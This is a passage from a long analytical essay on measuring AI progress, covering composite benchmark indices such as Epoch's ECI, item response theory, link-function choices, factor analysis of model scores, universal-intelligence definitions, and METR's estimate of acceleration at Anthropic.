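| B | 70% | 75% | 72.5 | 73.75 |

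Model A leads by 2.5 points when the tests count equally, and B leads by 6.25 when writing counts for three quarters of the total. A software company might prefer the first set of weights and a publisher the second. The scores don't determine which weights to use. Reweighting can reverse the order unless one model does at least as well as the other on every test.

The weights in a composite index affect how fast progress appears to be. If the best coding score rises by 20 points in a year and the best writing score by 4, an index of the two rises by 12 points with equal weights, but by only 8 if coding has a weight of 25% and writing 75%.

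An average of percentages cannot go above 100, so an index's makers eventually have to replace tests that models have mastered. If they swap the coding test for a harder one on which model A scores 30%, A's equally weighted index drops from 75 to 45, even though A has not changed. Statisticians call this re-basing. Artificial Analysis has re-based its index at least five times under the same name, so a forecaster who collected scores from announcements in different years would be mixing several scales. Retesting old models on the new tests would help, but weak models all score close to zero on hard tests, so the differences between them disappear.

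### Item response theory

Item response theory, which Zhu also used, does not average the scores. It rates models and tests together, much as an Elo calculation rates all the players from their results against one another. Epoch AI's composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α describes how sharply the test separates models. On a test with a high α, a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one.

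Suppose two tests both have α = 1, but one has difficulty 0 and the other has difficulty 3. A model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is about 88% and σ(−1) is about 27%, the model is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one. Both results give C = 2. A second model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. Since σ(1) is about 73%, it is 1 unit above the hard test, and its capability is 4. It is 2 units ahead of the first model, and the formula predicts it would score about 98% on the easy test.

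Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer starts with guesses for every C, D and α, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method needs overlap to link one benchmark to another.

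The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

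GPT-5's value is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because ECI is at best an interval scale, like degrees Celsius.

### A long series across saturated tests

The method can compare models across a wider range of ability than a single benchmark can. In data that Epoch AI published with the index, the early model Falcon-7B scored 7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%. On a mock version of an American mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%. GPT-5 scored only 27% on FrontierMath, a harder test. None of the three tests could separate all of these models well, but item response theory can place them on one scale because enough models took more than one of the tests. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in this way.

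To check the result, Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science test, and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The index also predicted individual benchmark scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks that had more than 40 results.

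This is good evidence that the index captures something many tests share, but weaker evidence that its steps are equal, because METR estimates horizons with a nearly identical form of formula, from tests that are also mostly about programming and related work. The comparison also requires taking the logarithm of the horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, if the index rose steadily by 15 points a year, the horizon would grow about eightfold each year.

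Item response theory does not remove the problem of weights either. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering each separately would make it count about twice as much, even though no question or answer had changed. Adding many new mathematics tests can similarly give mathematics more weight in the index.

Values also change when Epoch AI fits the formula to new data. In the figures that gave GPT-5's "high" setting 149.6, OpenAI's o3 had 144.3. In a later set, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 had 150 and o3 had 146.8. The gap between them shrank by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error but equal to more than a month of progress at the recent rate.

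### How the curve sets the size of a step

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This follows from the formula only if σ, the link function, is the right curve for converting the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

The logistic curve is a convention, and Lewis notes in *General capability* (2026) that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. The choice of curve can change the measured gains in capability. The table shows the yearly gains for a model family that scores 50%, 73% and 95% on the same test in three successive years, under the logistic curve and two asymmetric alternatives, where x is C − D and α is 1.

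| Link function | Gain from 50% to 73% | Gain from 73% to 95% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rises late, then fast: 1 − e^(−e^x) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Rises early, then slowly: e^(−e^(−x)) | 0.79 | 1.86 | 2.3 |

The scores are the same in every row, but the speed of progress increases by 100% under the logistic curve, about 30% under the second curve, and well over 100% under the third.

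A real index is less fragile than this example because it covers many tests of different difficulty. If harder tests keep arriving at a steady rate, the best models are always partway up some test's curve, and the distortions largely cancel. Lewis accepts that changing the link function would alter details, such as the gap between two neighbouring models, but not the broad picture. Even replacing ECI values with plain rankings barely changes the overall shape, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

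The distortions do not cancel if the best models' position on the curve changes over time. For instance, when more tests are close to saturation, more of the measured progress comes from the top of the curve, where the three link functions disagree most. The reverse can happen with new tests, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models still scored near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

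The formula also assumes that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts this. The assumption implies that moving from 22% to 37% takes the same gain in capability as moving from 88% to 95%, on any benchmark with the same slope. If researchers drop it and let each benchmark have its own rising curve, the data determine only how models rank in capability, and the index becomes an ordinal scale.

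The intervals would be better founded if all the tests had the same slope. One unit of capability would then always change the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, as a fixed gap in Elo ratings does for the odds of winning. But Epoch AI's benchmarks have different slopes, so testers would have to select or write a new set. Even then, the unit would measure only the odds of answering those questions correctly.

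### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's most important finding from the index is that progress sped up. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

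The earlier paper had found nearly the same thing, a 1.95-fold increase in pace in April 2024. Ho and colleagues had also tested their method on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of pace within two to three months, but when there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. The 2024 increase fell just short of the doubling their rule required to count as an acceleration.

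The values before the bend are also uncertain. GPT-4's score of 125.8, for example, has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point range equals more than two years of progress at the rate Epoch AI gives for that period. Such errors can change the slope of the early trend, so the size of the acceleration is less certain than it appears from the two rates.

Lewis offers a different explanation for the bend, based on changes in the tests. Designers make benchmarks that can separate current models, so a test's difficulty and slope depend on the models it is meant to measure. From 2024, many new benchmarks appeared, mainly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests.

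A steep test can exaggerate progress if the fit underestimates its slope. Suppose the best score on a new test with a true slope of 2 rises from 27% to 73% in a year. With the correct slope, capability has risen by 1 unit. If the fit assigns the test a slope of 1, like the older tests, the same scores imply a rise of 2 units, and progress appears twice as fast as it was. The fit can distinguish steeper tests from faster progress only if enough models have taken both kinds of test and all the tests share the assumed curve. ECI uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, while a human ability test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

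New tests can also change what the index measures. Suppose models improve by 1 unit a year at both reasoning and everything else until 2024, when reasoning speeds up to 2 units a year and everything else stays at 1. An index that weighted the two equally would speed up by 50%, while one that gave reasoning 90% of the weight would speed up by 90%. The acceleration in reasoning would be real in both cases, but the second index would make it look as if models were improving nearly twice as fast at everything.

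Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration in ECI also appeared in three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the next six months. ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

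Epoch AI also checked whether the result came only from developers releasing models more often. A company that splits one large advance into ten small releases adds more points to the chart without making faster progress. The analysts repeated the calculation with only the main numbered releases and with values filled in for every day between releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not trained their models for that setting. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not have been detectable.

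The result also fits Lewis's explanation, because WeirdML is a single test with a fairly low slope, and it did not change in 2024, when the mix of tests behind ECI did. Most of the tests in the mathematics index are newer and steeper. METR's original task suite combined three sets of tasks, and Lewis thinks the later, harder sets were also steeper. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Agreement between the three measures is less convincing if they all have the same weakness, but WeirdML is only one test, with little early data, and cannot show that they do.

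Results for individual companies help distinguish between the possible explanations. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the bend that year was in OpenAI's results. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025. If new tests had merely stretched the scale, both companies' models should have appeared to accelerate at the same time. A shift of the index towards reasoning could still explain the difference, because OpenAI was the first to release reasoning models.

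The acceleration in mathematics and programming is probably real, but Epoch AI warns that it may not extend to work that a computer cannot easily check. Whether progress in general capability sped up by 90% or by much less depends on which tests the index includes and how it spaces their scores.

### The estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace

The size of these steps became a practical matter in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff had worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, capabilities were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the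 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published measurement came from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link this data to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI values cannot be compared directly with public ECI values.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is based on one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (also reported in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned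 to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models also changed the estimate, raising it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a leap followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well. These descriptions lead to different forecasts because a steeper slope keeps adding to the total every year after a one-time leap has ended.

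The leap may be partly an effect of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. It also says the model may have been unusually large, in which case progress might slow again once training compute returned to its trend. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

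Nostalgebraist thinks the late timing suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024, but a year or more later. The measured acceleration would be just as large, but it would be weaker evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's similar acceleration.

Outsiders cannot answer these questions from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's overall judgment therefore rests on more than AECI, but AECI is the main evidence that other researchers can examine.

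### A safety threshold that needs equal steps

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, defined as a doubling of its pace. In August 2026 the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, giving a central estimate just below twofold and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

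In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

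A doubled pace on an index of capability has a definite meaning only if a point gained in 2026 represents the same increase in capability as a point gained in 2024. Otherwise, rescaling the index without changing the order of its scores could turn a factor of 1.97 into 1.5 or 2.5. This matters in practice because the choice of link function has the most effect near the top of a test, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

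A company can use an index as an alarm even if its steps may not be equal, just as a doctor can act on a questionnaire score. The company would have to fix the tests, the link function, the baseline period and the set of models in advance, so that arithmetic alone determined whether the index had crossed the threshold. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the result can vary when analysts make those choices afterwards. The lowest figure would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up, while the highest would put it well past the threshold.

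## Whether one general capability lies behind the scores

A composite index rates every AI model on a single scale, which is natural only if the tests behind it measure one thing. If they measure several things, the index is an average, and how fast it rises depends on the mix of tests. Psychologists have debated the same question about human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI researchers have borrowed the psychologists' main tool, factor analysis, to look for a general capability in AI models.

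### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests. The table shows the correlations between four of those tests.

| | US history | Maths word problems | Mathematical knowledge |
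|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| US history | – | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Maths word problems | – | – | 0.80 |

Suppose a single ability causes all these correlations. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with that ability, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.84 for everyday situations, 0.97 for US history and 0.69 for word problems reproduce the three correlations among those tests. For example, US history and word problems should correlate at about 0.67 (0.97 × 0.69), and they do. A loading of 0.80 for mathematical knowledge also gives the right correlation with US history. But these loadings predict a correlation of only 0.55 between the two mathematics tests (0.69 × 0.80), while the actual correlation is 0.80. The mathematics tests share something that the single ability doesn't explain,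 so an analyst would consider adding a second factor.

Software fits all the loadings at once, and the analyst decides how many factors to keep. One common method, parallel analysis, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors larger than those found in the random data.

A large first factor means one number can summarise much of how these models differ on these tests. It does not prove that one ability causes the differences, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If there were 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test drew on 60 of them at random, two tests would share about 36 skills and their scores would correlate at about 0.6 (36/60). Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no general ability existed.

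The method doesn't supply a natural unit either. Analysts usually set the standard deviation of the factor among the tested models to 1, so adding some much weaker models to the sample would make the unit larger.

### Studies of the general factor

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 across all 12 tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. Their general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, while the human one typically explains 40% to 50%. But a model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. To get an acceptable fit, they added a factor for knowledge and reading and allowed extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

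The tests were also fairly narrow. Nine of the 12 used MMLU questions, and none measured spatial ability, which broad human intelligence tests include. This narrowness probably made the general factor look stronger, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different result with 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors described the data best: reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), a trade-off that a single number would hide. The fit was poor with so few models, but a second method designed for small samples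 gave a similar grouping.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed a much larger sample of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor tracked each model's parameter count, and the thesis argues that it mostly stands in for size. Correcting for size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but far from all of it.

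The dominant factor in that study also depended on the curve assumed to link ability to scores. Stretching the scores near the top and bottom of each test, much as log-odds do, reduced the largest factor's share to 41% and gave a second factor nearly as much. This happened with or without the correction for size. The scores alone could not show which curve was right, so they could not show whether the models had one main capability or two.

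*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard. Each structure was scored on how well it predicted answers that were not used to fit it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general ability scored 0.90. A general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark scored 0.95, but so did a set of unrelated abilities with no general one. The main reason to prefer the structure with both general and separate abilities is that it reproduced the correlations between answers better than the unrelated abilities did.

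### One factor, but better predictions from several

These studies mostly used older models that anyone could download. Zhu examined recent leading models, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or jobs done with software tools. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

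The data contained one factor far larger than chance would produce. It measured 9.53, against 1.79 for random data. The second factor measured 0.91, against 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only the first. Zhu extracted three factors anyway to see how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

A curve based on release date alone accounted for about half the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

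Zhu also asked whether the work-based benchmarks measure something the others don't. If they did, they should form a separate factor once the time trend is removed. Under the rule fixed in advance, the data again supported only one factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the work-based benchmarks did group together, but the estimates were imprecise and the factors were strongly correlated.

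A test of prediction pointed the other way. Zhu hid the scores on one work-based benchmark and predicted them from the other 11, for models not used to fit the prediction. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be chance. It also appeared on seven of the eight other benchmarks, which suggests that the whole set has some structure that an average misses. The improvement therefore does not show that paid work needs a special ability. However, with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average beat the three factors.

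These results can both be right. A weak factor is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of 96, but it may still improve a prediction slightly. A company choosing between models would lose little by starting with a single index, though it would do better to look at the separate scores too.

### Agreement on order and agreement on steps

Another argument for a single capability is that very different measures give similar results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared ECI, which is based on benchmarks, with Arena ratings, which are based on votes. Across the 53 models that had both in April 2026, the correlation was 0.934 and the rank correlation 0.918. Answer-key errors could not affect Arena's votes, and voters' taste for long answers could not affect most benchmarks, so this agreement is good evidence that both measures reflect something real about the models.

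A high correlation is much weaker evidence about the sizes of the steps between models. Suppose ten models, released a year apart, score 1 through 10 on one scale and the squares of those numbers (1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100) on another. The two scales rank the models identically and have a correlation of 0.97, which is higher than the correlation between ECI and Arena. But the yearly gain is always one point on the first scale, while on the second it grows from 3 points to 19. So a high correlation cannot show whether progress is accelerating, just as a nearly unchanged ranking could not show how fast prices fell in Zhu's price study.

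Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar problem in their main study, which measured how far the models tested in academic papers lagged behind the best available. They used ECI to identify papers that had tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was already out. The gap between the two models was therefore always above zero on ECI, but the median gap on the Artificial Analysis index was zero.

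Correlations over a wide range of models can also hide disagreement between measures about the best models. Almost any sensible measure would place a model from 2026 above one from 2023. That agreement raises the correlation, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know how much the best model improved last year.

### The case against one dimension

Comparing models with one another does not show whether they match people equally well at different tasks. Suppose that at mathematics, three successive generations of a model match an average adult, a professional mathematician and the best mathematician alive, while at handling objects they match a child of one, two and three. Each generation is better than the last at both, so the rank correlation is perfect, but no person has the third generation's combination of abilities. METR's time horizons are also much shorter for using a computer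 through its screen than for software tasks. "Human level" would therefore fall at very different points on a general scale, depending on the task.

A single scale gives each test its own difficulty. It can therefore account for AI doing better at mathematics than at handling objects, as long as tests keep the same order of difficulty from one model to the next. But developers choose what to train their models for, and the trade-off Burnell and colleagues found between reasoning and text prediction suggests that training can change that order.

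The general factor also depends on the choice of tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that only look dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness about refusals. If half the benchmarks in a general index measured safety, it would be hard to find one factor in it. The makers of an index can reasonably reply that refusing a request is behaviour rather than capability, but they have to decide what counts as capability before they begin the analysis.

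The results also depend on which models are included. Public leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of a few popular models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that these copies bias the structure towards the most common model families. In Zhu's data, keeping only one configuration of each model raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that unrelated skills will correlate if they all improve over time. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14 because older children are taller and know more words, not because a single ability produces both. The same can happen with AI. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by one unit a year, and individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of one unit. The two skills will have a correlation of about 0.68 among models released evenly over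 five years, but only about 0.08 among models from a single year.

Zhu acknowledges that strong correlations are as consistent with shared growth over time as with a single capability. Removing the time trend is only a partial test, because it would also remove much of the variation in a general capability that had improved over time. The first factor was still the largest after the adjustment, so shared growth probably does not fully explain the correlations.

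An AI index may be useful for some purposes even if no single general capability lies behind the scores. A consumer price index is useful although no single force moves the prices of both bread and rent. An AI index could likewise track the average change in many skills, but its makers would then have to justify the weight given to each skill, as statisticians do for prices.

### Universal intelligence

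Instead of looking for a general capability in the data, some researchers have tried to define one. The best-known attempt is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, the system that chooses the actions, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is anything a program could simulate that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits about one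 in a million.

The result is a single number that covers every possible task and doesn't depend on what people happen to be good at, but nobody can compute it. To find K(μ), one would have to show that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs would run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of them. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers can estimate a simplified version by testing agents on a sample of short random programs, but they have to choose a programming language.

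That choice also affects the exact formula. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. On a machine with the rules of chess built in, a program for chess could be only a few bits long. Suppose there are two environments, a board game and a maze. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, and agent B earns the reverse. If the game takes 3 bits and the maze 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A scores 0.119 and B scores 0.053. On a machine where the game takes 5 bits and the maze 3, the agents swap scores.

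An environment's weight can depend heavily on the choice of machine, even though, as defenders point out, program lengths on two machines differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. If the translator is 100 bits long, the weight could change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that changing the machine can take even AIXI, an ideal agent with the highest possible score on one machine, almost to the lowest score on another. Universal intelligence therefore depends on human choices as much as a benchmark index does, though it makes the choice explicit.

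### Efficiency at learning

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy it with enough training data or by building the answers into the system. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, its score on a task is

difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

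averaged over a chosen range of tasks. If one program reaches a certain level at chess after 10,000 practice games and another needs 10 million, the first has learned more efficiently, although both now play equally well. Chollet created the ARC series of puzzles to test this ability, with tasks that should be new to the system and require little specialised knowledge.

The full definition measures difficulty, knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like universal intelligence, it can't be computed in general and depends on the choice of reference machine. Someone must also choose the range of tasks, and Chollet favours tasks that resemble what people can learn. For a language model, experience would presumably include trillions of words of training text, which developers seldom describe in detail. An ARC score avoids these calculations, but it has the usual weaknesses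 of a benchmark percentage.

Efficiency may also be a poor guide to what users want. A hospital needs correct diagnoses, and it gains nothing if the model learned to make them from fewer examples. But a company whose work changes every month might care more about how quickly a model learns than about what it already knows.

### Fixed scales for separate abilities

The ADeLe programme measures AI models on several scales instead of giving each a single number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present 18 rubrics for what a question can demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or more. An AI model used the rubrics to rate questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers then compared the ratings with the answers of 15 language models.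 A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Unlike factor scores, these levels don't depend on which other models are in the sample, so a model from 2030 could go on the same scale as one from 2025. The profiles also predicted success on individual questions well, even for kinds of task that the prediction method had not been trained on. A profile can also show why a model fails, which a benchmark average cannot.

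But the profile can't show an overall rate of progress until someone decides how much each of the 18 scales should count. The ratings also depend on the AI model that applies the rubrics, which may misrate questions that are too hard for it. The rubrics alone support only an ordinal scale, since written descriptions can rank questions by difficulty without making the levels equally far apart.

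## The argument that no natural metric exists, premise by premise

Neither factor analysis nor attempts to define intelligence have produced a unit of general AI capability. The weaknesses of the other candidate measures add up to a broader argument:

1. A law of AI progress needs a workable variable, meaning a quantity that meets the six conditions drawn from transistor count.
2. Well-defined measures, such as training compute and loss, are only loosely tied to what people care about.
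3. Measures closer to what people care about, such as benchmark scores, have no fixed unit.
4. Combining such measures does not create a unit.

If all four premises are true, no candidate does for AI what transistor count did for chips.

### Whether forecasters need a workable variable

Transistor count was only a rough proxy for what buyers wanted, yet companies planned around it for decades. This suggests a useful forecast needs only a stable relation between a quantity forecasters can extrapolate and an outcome they state in advance.

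Suppose a publisher finds that models scoring above 80% on some test translate its contracts well enough to need no second translator. To plan its hiring, the publisher only has to know when an affordable model will pass 80%, not whether a model that scores 80% is twice as good as one that scores 40%.

But the relation has to last, and in AI such relations have stopped holding within a few years. Loss on web text, for example, is a much poorer guide to reasoning models than to earlier ones. The link between transistors and performance changed too, but engineers knew from Dennard's rules why it held and could foresee the problem of leakage, whereas AI forecasters have usually learned that a relation had failed only afterwards.

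So forecasters can work without a workable variable, as long as they check each link separately. A law like Moore's does more, because it lets chip designers, equipment suppliers and software companies all plan from one curve. The premise is right about such laws, but it is too strong if it is meant to cover all forecasting.

### Whether compute and loss must stay loosely tied to value

Defenders of compute can say that it tracks performance only loosely because training methods change. Among models trained in the same way, compute and loss predict performance well. Transistor count's usefulness as a metric also depended on a shared method, Dennard's scaling rules. If AI developers settled on one way of training models, compute might become as informative as transistor count was in the late 1990s.

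They are unlikely to settle, though, while better methods can produce a more useful model from less compute, as very likely happened with GPT-5. The premise therefore holds for the field today, but it may not always hold.

### Whether closer measures lack a fixed unit

Time horizons and prices are the obvious counterexamples. Minutes and inflation-adjusted dollars are fixed units, and people care about how much work AI can do and what it costs.

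Time horizons are expressed in human time, which measures the tasks rather than the AI's ability. Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks for any external measure of this kind: whether it predicts how hard tasks are for AI, and whether equal differences on it mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Human time passes the first check on METR's software tasks. It fails the second, because two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. An extra minute of time horizon therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability.

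Price is a stronger counterexample, because the cost of a fixed level of performance could support a technology law, at least until people stop caring about that level. The argument's conclusion therefore applies only to how quickly the best models improve.

### Whether combining measures could create a unit

Makers of composite indices can reply that they had reasons for their choice of curve. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve for ECI partly because benchmark scores roughly follow one as training compute grows and as time passes. But if compute justifies the curve, the index's unit comes from compute, since each step stands for a fixed multiple of it. Using time as the justification instead makes steady progress an assumption of the scale.

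The history of temperature is a better reply. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists progressed from rough instruments to a real unit. They first needed fixed points, and early proposals included the melting point of butter and the air temperature in deep cellars. Even boiling water was unreliable, because its temperature varied with the vessel and with how vigorously it boiled. In the 1770s a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

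Fixed points did not determine the spacing of the degrees between them. Three thermometers can each be marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, with the tube divided evenly in between, and still disagree. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already need to know the temperature.

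In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well. That made air the better standard but didn't prove that it expanded evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule showed how far real gases departed from the ideal, so scientists could correct the air thermometers they had relied on.

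Nobody in 1750 could have shown that thermometers that disagreed with each other would lead to a unit, so the present disagreement among AI measures doesn't show that they never will. But the thermometer makers had three advantages.

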